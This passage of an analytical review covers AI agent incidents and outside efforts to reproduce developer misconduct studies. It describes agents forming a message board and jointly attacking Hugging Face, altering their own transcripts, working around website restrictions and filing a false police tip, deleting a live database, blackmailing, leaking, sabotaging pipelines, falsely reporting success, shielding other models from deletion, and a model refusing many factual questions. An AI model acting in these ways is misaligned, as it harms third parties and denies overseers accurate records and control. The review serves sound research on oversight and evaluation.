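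They needed both the transcripts and the board to run the check. Outside reviewers in future cases would benefit from asking for two overlapping sets of records, even if each is smaller.

### Altered records and an analyst that had taken part

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the log show something other than what it had done. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none, but they say they can't rule them out because a well-made forgery would be harder to detect.

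OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 altered transcripts. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log from the one it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI did not observe these cases, but neither report confirms or rules out either explanation. The answer matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to supervise agents.

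The main findings do not depend on any one transcript being accurate, because hundreds of agents described the same events, the message board recorded them separately, and Hugging Face saw the incoming attack. The altered records make rare events harder to rule out. If one agent out of 1,200 had planned something worse and hidden it well, this investigation could have missed it.

The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, and say they often had to defer to the agents on the rest. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this could weaken their conclusions.

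Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' reasons look better, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on Sol, so it also had a conflict of interest. Earlier experiments had shown that a model sometimes mislabels a transcript when it objects to how the label will be used. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

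A model from another developer would have been better on this point, but sending OpenAI's unredacted transcripts to a competitor was not realistic. Hugging Face had analysed its logs with a downloadable model on its own machines, and the same arrangement might have worked here if OpenAI had offered it to the investigators. Even a partial check would have helped, such as having a second model label the motives of the same 100 agents and counting how often the two models agreed.

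### The dispute over the terms

Wijk and colleagues call the investigation "an excellent precedent" for outside inquiries into such incidents. Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, say that its terms ruled out real independence. They object mainly to OpenAI's power over what the investigators could look at and publish.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report had over 100, so they had to paraphrase some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators made changes in response to its comments on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone.

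The investigators had one safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not acknowledge. It says that OpenAI did not. If the two sides had failed to agree on a serious omission, the investigators could have said so there. But the statement covers only deletions, so readers cannot learn from it whether any emphasis was softened or whether there were questions that nobody was allowed to ask.

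In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Even honest investigators will face this pressure if they depend on companies to invite them back.

The report is good evidence that the pressure did not determine its main conclusions. It contradicts OpenAI on motive, and it describes altered transcripts where OpenAI offers reassurance. Mowshowitz, who was disappointed by OpenAI's version, found the outside report far more alarming. The investigators were unpaid, and the credits were of little use to them beyond the investigation. They saw raw reasoning that developers seldom show to outsiders.

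The critics' objection to the investigation's scope is stronger. When OpenAI first disclosed the attack, METR called for investigations into the motives behind such misconduct and into how training and deployment gave rise to them, The Decoder reported. The agreement METR then signed covered the motives but excluded the training. The resulting study of what the agents did is largely independent, but the public has to rely on OpenAI alone to say why its models had become inclined to do it, why its staff let the June run continue and whether its repairs will work. Some critics would prefer investigators with the legal powers of those who examine plane crashes.

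### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, have acted outside a test. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

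In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The false tip did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face but took much longer to come to light. Hugging Face had noticed the damage and announced it, which helped OpenAI connect its agents to the attack a week after it ended. The recipients of the false tip had no reason to raise the alarm, because a filter had dealt with it. Quiet incidents like this one can easily go unrecorded, and they may well be the most common kind.

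Both companies' assurances are self-assessments and deserve equal weight. Anthropic used the word "minimal" in assessing its own model's conduct, and OpenAI described the July attack as an "outlier scenario."

### Why incidents give no rate

The Hugging Face attack showed in July 2026 that agents in separate test environments can find one another and attack a third party together. The attack took place in real systems, so the usual worry that a model was only playing a part in an artificial scenario does not apply.

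Calculating how often this happens requires knowing the number of occasions on which it could have happened. The July investigators know fairly well how many agents took part, but they give the total number of agents only as "tens of thousands". If OpenAI launched 20,000, then 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. If it launched 90,000, the figures are 1.3% and 0.8%. The figure that more than 90% joined covers only agents already active on the board. The dataset did not include transcripts from the many agents that never found the board, so the investigators could not compare the two groups.

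OpenAI does have such data. Its report includes a chart of how often agents used the board at different levels of reasoning effort, and participation generally went up with effort. It also gives enough figures to work out how strongly the board's traffic was tied to unsolved exercises. The 198 exercises that no model had solved make up 22% of the set but 93% of those discussed. For any one exercise, the relative chance of being discussed was therefore

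(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Because the total number of exercises is known, this ratio is better evidence about the cause than the count of 700 attackers. It does not show how many exercises are impossible. ExploitGym's creators put the impossible share at 30% to 40%, compared with OpenAI's 22%. One possible reason for the gap is that a model can "solve" an impossible exercise by cheating.

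The 700 attackers were not independent pieces of evidence, because they read the same messages and mostly ran on the same model. With a correlation of only 0.1 between agents, the effective sample size is about ten. For estimating how often such a group forms, the whole attack is closer to one observation.

Other observations weigh against calling the July incident a fluke. Agents had built message boards in May and June. OpenAI wiped one on 6 July, and two days later agents set up another by different means. These cases are not independent either, since the research model had learned during a period when an earlier board was in use. Even so, OpenAI's own chronology shows the same factors occurring together several times in ten weeks, which counts against its statement that the incident arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

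After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of a finished product. One passage of the report names that product as ChatGPT and another as Codex, the company's coding agent. The reduction is encouraging, but OpenAI does not give the starting rate. A hundredfold reduction from 10% would leave one attempt in 1,000 runs, while the same reduction from 0.1% would leave one in 100,000. OpenAI's earlier replay of coding tasks from internal traffic is more useful for judging ordinary work, because the company published both the number of tasks and the rate.

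The numerator is also doubtful when people count published incidents across companies. A developer's number of reported incidents is roughly

reports = runs × chance of misconduct × chance of detection × chance of publication

Suppose two developers each complete a million runs and publish every case of misbehavior they detect. The first developer's model misbehaves once in 50,000 runs, and the developer detects half the cases, which makes 10 reports. The second developer's model misbehaves once in 20,000 runs, but the developer detects only a tenth of the cases, which makes 5. The second developer appears twice as safe, although its model misbehaves two and a half times as often. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, but ranking companies by such a list would make those that search hardest for incidents look less safe.

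Whether anyone detects an incident often depends on luck. Willison gives the chronology of another case, in which agents that apparently belonged to OpenAI posted to a dormant German wiki for software developers. A volunteer moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On a wiki without an attentive moderator, the posts might have gone unnoticed. The case is also hard to count in statistics, because it could be recorded as one incident, two or 13,000.

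## Attempts by outside researchers to reproduce the findings

Outsiders can in principle repeat a developer's experiment, though nobody can restage the Hugging Face attack exactly as it happened. Replication can mean any of four tests, and a finding can pass one and fail another. Running the original prompts and code on the original model checks whether the reported rate was accurate. Running them on other models shows how widely the behaviour occurs. Testing the same claim in a new setting shows whether it depends on the details of one scenario. Rescoring the original transcripts, using people or a different LLM judge, checks only how the researchers sorted the runs.

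What a developer releases determines which tests outsiders can carry out.

| Developer study | Available to outsiders | Same model | Other models | New setting | Rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, 2025 | Prompts and code | While the model is on offer | Yes | Yes | New runs only |
| Sabotage, fraud and leak scenarios, 2026 | All transcripts, the Petri program | Approximately | Approximately | Yes | Yes |
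| Anthropic's group experiments, August 2026 | A description | No | No | Yes | No |
| Organisations of agents, 2026 | Prompts, code and graders | While the model is on offer | Yes | Yes | New runs only |
| Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace | Code | While the model is on offer | Yes | Yes | New runs only |
| Project Vend | A description, part of the prompt | No | No | Yes | No |
| Emotional use of ChatGPT | Classifier prompts | No | On other conversations | Yes | No |
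| OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack | A description | No | No | Yes | By invited investigators only |
| Anthropic's incident report, October 2026 | A summary without names | No | No | Only roughly | No |

Researchers can rerun the 2026 scenarios only approximately, because a second model generates the colleagues' replies during each run and no two runs use identical material. In its October incident report, Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly because the organisations asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

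Several outside researchers have rerun the 2025 blackmail scenarios, whose methods Anthropic released for that purpose. By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an outside rerun of the 2026 scenarios or of the consulting-firm experiment. No one seems to have rescored the 760 transcripts that Lynch and colleagues posted for their three main scenarios either, although it would cost little. GPT-5.5 checked 200 of the pipeline transcripts and found no covert sabotage. If someone read a random 60 of these and also found none, GPT-5.5 would probably have missed sabotage in fewer than 6% of the 200.

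### Reruns on the same models

The UK AI Security Institute hosts a version of the blackmail code that runs in Inspect, its testing software. The documentation gives the most direct comparison with Anthropic's figures, using ten runs per row. The last column below shows the probability of a result at least this far from Anthropic's rate, in the same direction, if that rate were exactly right.

| Model and scenario | Anthropic's rate | Rerun | Chance |
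|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 90% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail, no conflict over goals | 86% | 80% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, blackmail | 65% | 30% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, blackmail | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4, leaking, no threat of replacement | 57% | 100% | 0.4% |

Most rows are individually consistent with the original, but the five blackmail rows fit less well when combined. At Anthropic's rates, 50 runs would produce about 34 cases of blackmail, and the rerun produced 26. A shortfall this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The rerun found more leaking than the original, so the new version does not give uniformly lower scores.

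*From 8B to Frontier*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, ran the same Inspect version 100 times with GPT-4.1 and found blackmail in 91% of runs, with a Wilson interval of 84% to 95%. The published rates for this model on nominally the same test are therefore 60%, 80% and 91%. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. The Institute's table reports a "harmfulness score", while *From 8B to Frontier* uses a classifier's verdict on whether the model carried out the harmful act, and notes that the two can differ. All three figures support the claim that GPT-4.1 usually blackmails in this scenario, but they are not a sound basis for comparing it with a model that somebody else tested and scored.

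### Reruns on other models

The same project had begun with smaller models. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, posted in April 2026, ran seven models with 8 to 72 billion parameters through the blackmail scenario 100 times each. Three never blackmailed anyone, while Google's Gemma 3 12B did so most often, in 28% of runs. Size was a poor predictor of the blackmail rate, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 blackmailed someone in only 3% of runs.

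Adding three lines to the prompt affected the rate more than model size did. The lines told the model to use all available information, including personal information, and that all strategies were acceptable. With them, Ministral 8B's rate rose from 18% to 68%, and Gemma's rose to 61%. An instruction not to endanger people roughly halved both models' original rates. Anthropic's finding therefore extends to small models, but a single percentage for any of them is hard to interpret without the wording of the prompt.

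The May study covered 22 models from nine developers, and tested some of them on corporate espionage and on a scenario in which the model can let an executive die. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the harmful action in at most 1% of runs in each of the three scenarios. Other developers' models did not show the same improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs, and DeepSeek V3.2 let the executive die in all 100 runs.

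These results do not predict how models behave in the newer scenarios. GPT-5.4 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it tampered with the founder's records in 17 of 20 runs of the 2026 fraud scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 6 of 20. Even within the older set, Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs. An outside researcher who reran only the best-known scenario would get a badly wrong ranking of the models for other kinds of misconduct.

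### Why some newer models pass

The May study attributes the near-zero rates to better reasoning about ethics. A reader replied that the models may simply have recognised that they were being tested. The study's own account of Sonnet 4.6 makes this plausible, because the model identified the scenario as a test and named the manipulation tactics in it.

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) rebuilt the blackmail and espionage scenarios to test whether prompting a model to name everyone affected by a decision would reduce misconduct. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI took no harmful action in 48 runs, with or without the added prompt. The researchers suggest that developers now train their models against the public scenarios. The upper Wilson limit on the rate of harmful action is 7.4% for all the runs together but 24% for any one model. In the 12 blackmail runs with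 the added prompt, the response limit cut the model off before it stated its final action, so the researchers had to infer the outcome from its reasoning.

Anthropic's account supports their explanation for one of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had trained on dilemmas resembling the test. It says it did not train later models this way, but Sonnet 4.6 also passes. The scores of Gemini and DeepSeek also show that publishing a scenario does not by itself make it useless. That happens only if a developer trains its models in response, and outsiders cannot tell from the score whether the training was narrow practice on the test or something broader.

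Some researchers have used the scenarios for other purposes. *TrustMI* (2026), for instance, uses the blackmail and leaking scenarios to test a method for controlling how much a model trusts its users. The six models it tests are all open-weight, which means anyone can download and keep them.

### Did the models blackmail to save themselves?

Anthropic presented blackmail partly as a response to the threat of replacement, and many readers took it as evidence of a drive for self-preservation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested this explanation on four open-weight models in *Thought Branches* (2025). For each model, they collected 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail. At each sentence, they had the model regenerate the rest of the chain 100 times, then compared the outcomes with and without that sentence's content.

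Removing sentences about survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", barely changed the distribution of outcomes, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 (zero means no change). These sentences seldom reappeared once removed. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are closer to a rationalisation than a cause.

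The threat of replacement still matters. When the April study removed it and left only the conflict over goals, none of the three small models tested blackmailed anyone. With the threat but no conflict, the rate was at most 1%. The larger Opus 4 blackmailed with the threat alone, both in Anthropic's tests and in the Institute's rerun. The threat in the emails can therefore affect a model's behavior by some route other than the model's own statements about survival. These results don't cast doubt on the blackmail rates, but they weaken the usual explanation for them.

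### Rebuilding real incidents with a control

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University studied incidents using matched controls, which many developer studies lack. They used AI agents to turn public incident reports into experiments, each with two offline copies of the situation that differ only in the cause given in the report. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which was used for both development and the public site. In one copy of this incident, running the software tests wipes the live records, while in the other the tests use a temporary database. Ordinary code then checks whether the records survived, so the result does not depend on an LLM judge.

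Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions that contained the blamed cause, and in at most 1% of those without it. This is strong evidence that the reports often identify a real cause. Wang and colleagues also say that they reproduced the harm in 89% of 108 replications, but that figure includes cases that succeeded only after further attempts. In the main runs, harm occurred in 57 of the 108, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32. The researchers then retried the other 51. Older or weaker models produced the harm in 23 of them, and 16 more succeeded after changes such as giving the agent more turns. Searching until some model fails shows that a failure is possible, as it does in the developers' own scenarios, but it provides little evidence of how often current models fail.

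The catalogue of incidents behind the experiments limits what can be concluded from developers' simulated workplaces about harm so far. Of 72 incidents that did real damage, 62 involved no attacker, and most of the damage came from agents that did their task but missed an ordinary hazard or had too much authority. Only 10 came mainly from agents going beyond their goal. Incidents that reach the news are not a random sample, and language models assigned the causes. Even so, a company that tests only for blackmail and sabotage could miss the more common causes of damage.

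Wang and colleagues also recreated the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that could not finish their tasks began to communicate. Seventy copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on an offline network, and half lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted.

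The result supports the link between unsolvable tasks and the message board in OpenAI's report. It also weakens OpenAI's description of the incident as a rare combination of events, at least for this step, since mentioning the board was enough to start agents using it. But the collaboration that followed in July did not recur. No agent that held a key opened the board, so no agent received help. The published p-value of 0.0003 is too small because the calculation treats every agent as independent, but the agents that used the board read one another's posts.

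The researchers conclude that a rule against messaging did not work, because 39 of 50 agents without a key broke it. That version was also the only one with a sentence about scoring, so it cannot show how much difference the rule made. The test did not include the escape from OpenAI's systems or the attack itself.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty invited AI researchers tried to trick or overload six AI agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and few limits on the commands it could run.

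In one of the eleven case studies, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she did not own, to keep a fictional password secret. She later asked Ash to delete the email about the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing and twice approved what Ash called the "nuclear" option. Ash then reset its email setup, lost access to its own mail and reported success without properly checking whether the secret was gone.

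The case supports two findings from the developers' studies. Agents take instructions from people who have no authority over them, as Claudius did when customers talked it into discounts, and they can wrongly report success. But Ash had not checked its work, whereas Gemini deliberately left its sabotage out of its report. The study is therefore not evidence that agents commonly sabotage tasks they object to. Unlike the agents in OpenAI's July tests, these agents also seldom acted on their own initiative, even when told to, and usually asked for instructions. However, faults in the scheduling software explain some of their passivity in the first days.

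Shapira and colleagues say that they were not trying to estimate failure rates, and that one counterexample is enough to demonstrate a vulnerability. They also describe five cases in which the agents resisted, including a refusal to help forge an email. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge that OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, is not meant for use by several people at once, and that their set-up did not follow its security advice. The breaches are therefore poor evidence about an assistant set up as recommended. The researchers published their chat logs, so others can check whether the case studies describe the conversations fairly.

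### Agents that protect other agents

In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that agents used various tactics to keep other AI models from being deleted, without being told to and against their assigned task. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* quotes the computer scientist Dawn Song, a co-author, warning that a model set to monitor another might not report its failures.

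Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute objected that the study attributes human traits to the models, which are "just doing weird things". John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai thought the behaviour could come from training on human writing, in which people protect one another. Other critics suspect that the models recognised they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, a co-author, replied that the team uses the term "peer-preservation" to describe an outcome, without claiming a motive.

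That reply is fair, but many readers will still infer a motive from the name. Testing whether the motive is loyalty requires a comparison with other things an agent might hesitate to destroy. If the agent is just as reluctant to delete a database, it is cautious about deletion in general. The outcome matters to a company that relies on one model to supervise another, whatever the cause. In this respect the study agrees with the mislabelling experiments of Lynch and colleagues, which are better evidence of why models shield one another because they included a control.

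### Crime totals from simulated societies

Emergence AI, an American company that builds agent software for businesses, ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each for about two weeks. The rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, and agents could die if they ran out of energy or the others voted them out. Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026) reported the number of crimes for each model.

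| World | Crimes | Duration or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | More than 680 | Still rising after 15 days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Levelled off after seven agents had died |
| Grok 4.1 | 183 | Reached within four days, then all died |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| Claude | 0 | All survived |

Gemini's agents committed about 45 crimes per day and Grok's about 46. Gemini's total is nearly four times Grok's because Grok's agents died. GPT-5 Mini's good record is also misleading, because its agents did too little even to stay alive.

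Each model also had only one world, and a second Gemini world might have turned out quite differently. The company has a commercial interest too, since it sells to businesses that worry about controlling agents. The figures may still be accurate, but they cannot support a ranking of the models.

The most useful observation is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed world, although they had committed none among themselves. If repeated runs showed the same result, there would be reason to doubt that the truces in Anthropic's all-Claude experiments would carry over to mixed groups.

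### Small grants and short projects

Outside work of this kind can be quick. *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* (Hall, December 2026) described projects that researchers had completed in six weeks with money from a newsletter's paying subscribers. In one project, Yaosheng Xu of Purdue University took an existing test of whether models would help with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance and extended it to requests to harm a particular person. Twenty models refused 84% of nearly 3,000 requests, but only about half of the direct requests to uncover someone's identity or infer private details.

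The project's many tests all come from 18 requests that Xu wrote and presented in different disguises. They cover six kinds of harm, with about three requests for each, so the weakness on identities may depend on the wording of a few requests. The project tests a new claim on many models and does not examine how agents treat one another. Hall writes that Anthropic now uses the original version in its system cards, which shows that developers can adopt outside tests.

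Derek Holliday of George Washington University asked four models more than 30,000 times for advice about proposed data centres. Where the resident in the prompt lived explained at most 3% of the variation in the advice. The study concerns influence on voters, but it measured only the models' advice, not whether anyone followed it, so it neither supports nor contradicts the persuasion trials.

The programme also paid for work on agents in the workplace. Hall had earlier studied this subject with Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, in experiments on how hours of repetitive tasks change the attitudes that agents express. Gizmodo covered the experiments in *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose*. They measured expressed attitudes, not actions such as the sabotage and blackmail in the developers' scenarios.

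### Practical obstacles

An exact rerun requires the same model, but developers withdraw old models and never release some others. For example, OpenAI says it has shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders cannot test it. Open-weight models avoid this problem, which is one reason outsiders use them so often, but the most capable models are not open-weight.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Cooper and Velásquez found that GPT-5.4-nano failed to mention any uncertainty in at least half of its answers to moral dilemmas. A day later, with the same prompt on the same cloud service, it mentioned uncertainty in all 30 dilemmas. If the true failure rate had still been 50%, the chance of this result would have been about one in a billion. They think an unannounced update is the most likely explanation. A researcher who tried to reproduce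 the original finding a day later would have concluded that it was wrong.

A developer's safety filters can block part of an outside researcher's experiment. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in 30 of the 108 replications, and a set-up error removed 15 more. In the remaining 63, the model caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same cases. The comparison is fair for those sessions, but the model might have behaved differently in the situations that the filter blocked. A developer can switch off such filters when testing its own model. Terms of service may further restrict outside researchers.

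Cost depends mainly on how long the agents work. The April study of blackmail cost less than $20, most of it for classifying the answers, and Wang and colleagues' set of replications costs between $0.54 and $47 per model. Long experiments with several agents are much more demanding. Anthropic's backend conflict experiment uses 120 runs per model, each with three agents working for up to four hours, or up to 1,440 hours of agent time. A university group could afford a few such runs, but not enough to usefully estimate how often the agents reach a truce.

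Random variation makes small reruns hard to interpret. Gemini covertly sabotaged the pipeline in 11 of 20 runs. Another 20 runs under identical conditions could easily produce anything from 5 to 17 cases of sabotage, so a result of 6 would not refute the first study. Telling a true rate of 60% from one of 80% takes about 80 runs of each, far more than the ten in the Institute's comparison.

Whether a failure occurs seems to be more repeatable than exactly how often it occurs. Wang and colleagues ran 15 of their replications another 30 times with one model, GPT-5.6-luna. Every replication that had produced harm before produced it again, and none of the others did.

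## Disclosure, access and the independence of reviewers

Replication depends on what developers disclose, and four surveys indicate how much they usually disclose. None of the surveys was designed to study research on agents' behaviour, so their percentages need some interpretation.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group of seven that averaged 36.

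The fall in scores from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much the companies changed. The researchers revised the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI. They also collected the information themselves for six companies, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. New entrants do not explain the whole fall, because six companies scored in both years lost an average of 15.5 points. But harder questions would lower a company's score even if it disclosed as much as before.

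The index's findings on evaluations matter more for behaviour studies than the total does. It found that companies test their main models extensively, but often publish too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This affects the blackmail scenarios, where a near-zero score may come from training on similar dilemmas. Anthropic disclosed such training for two models, but in a research post months after their release.

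Staufer and colleagues checked 20 evaluation reports, dated October 2023 to February 2025, for information about the evaluators. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on nine items. Scores averaged 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers how evaluators were chosen, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Only three reports scored above zero on integrity. All three came from developers, and on this item they mostly described contracts with the people who provided a human baseline. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR and AISI, all scored zero on integrity.

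Readers therefore used to learn little about a report's independence from an outsider's name on it. This conclusion rests on a small sample, and the scores measure what the reports contain, not how well the evaluators worked. The newest report in the sample is almost two years old, and METR now opens its reports with a statement on redactions.

Comparing companies is difficult too, because each chooses its own tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one release. The percentages count a benchmark that appeared once the same as GPQA Diamond, which many developers report, so a typical reader of the announcements would find more overlap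 than they suggest. The study leaves out system cards, where developers publish many of their behaviour tests, so it gives only indirect reason to suspect that developers choose those tests selectively too.

The lowest figure, 4%, comes from the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), which reviewed 9,439 papers by five AI companies and six US universities. It is the share that dealt with what happens once a model is in use, such as whether it misleads people or causes financial harm. The summary describes this inconsistently, as a share of generative AI papers, of corporate AI papers and of corporate safety research. GPT-4o-mini sorted the papers, and the summary gives no error rate, though even a low one could substantially change a share this small.

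The review also stops at March 2025. Project Vend, Magentic Marketplace and the trials with analysts and voters came later. The figure supports the claim that researchers long neglected deployed systems, but it is weak evidence about whether they still do.

### Who controls an outside assessment

The table gives the usual arrangement for seven kinds of assessor. Individual contracts vary, and many are not public.

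| Assessor | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Can the developer remove text? | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Developer | Developer | Yes | Developer |
| Fellows funded by the developer | Fellow and company mentors | Developer | Rarely stated | Rarely stated |
| Commercial partners | Contract | Often the developer | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
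| Rival developer | The rival | The rival | Rarely stated | The rival |
| Unpaid evaluators under agreement | Negotiation | Donors, while the developer supplies computing | Usually, if it is not public | Usually the evaluator |
| Government institute | The institute, within the access it gets | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement | The institute |
| Researchers with public access | The researchers | Grants, universities or themselves | No | The researchers |

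Employees have the least independence, though a company's board can add a check. A safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a model's release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public. The group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who does not also sit on the company's board.

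Fellows are harder to classify. The Gemini sabotage study had an Anthropic fellow as its lead author, and the trial with analysts had one among its three authors. A fellow can publish under their own name and leave, but depends on the company for money and may hope for a job there. When the subject is a competitor's model, the fellow's interests align with the company's.

Commercial partners need to keep their customers, which can affect when they disclose problems. Irregular, a company that builds test environments for AI developers, found that one of its scenarios was behind incidents that several customers disclosed from 30 July 2026 onward. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that it fixed the problem before the first disclosure and then held its report until all the affected customers had commented. This was courteous, but the public heard the customers' accounts first.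 Commercial ties do not always keep partners silent. On the day Anthropic published a more reassuring account, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had formed price cartels.

Rival developers have the money and expertise to test each other's models thoroughly. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so they gave few wrong answers but were less useful.

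Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that rivalry did not determine the outcome. But each company knew the other was about to publish on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Each also used tests it had developed on its own models, so a difference in scores could come from unfamiliar prompts or software. The arrangement depended on both companies' consent. That same month, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over a breach of its terms, but had promised to keep access open for safety testing.

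Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but unless they have legal powers, they need its permission to test a model before release. AISI, for example, did not have early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. In general, researchers with only public access have the most freedom to choose questions and publish answers but the least to examine, because they cannot see a model's raw reasoning, its training or the developer's logs.

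### One evaluator under different terms

METR shows how much the terms can vary for one organisation in a single year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risks inside four companies, February to March | Release of non-public evidence | METR reports no important redactions beyond those it notes |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Release of non-public information | METR says the text acknowledges every important redaction |
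| Review of Anthropic's chapter on misalignment, October | The whole text, and whether it appeared | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, November | Release of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, from backlist, reproduces METR's statement that the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

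Anthropic had more power over the October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge its reasoning but had no separate evidence they could use to contradict it.

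Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive "employee-like access" and will publish its results. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The more access evaluators have to a company, the more of what they find is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports its main conclusions but omits most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The assessment's subject partly explains the difference from the October review, since information about the speed of a company's research is more useful to competitors than its views on misalignment.

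METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where the gaps are but cannot judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions.

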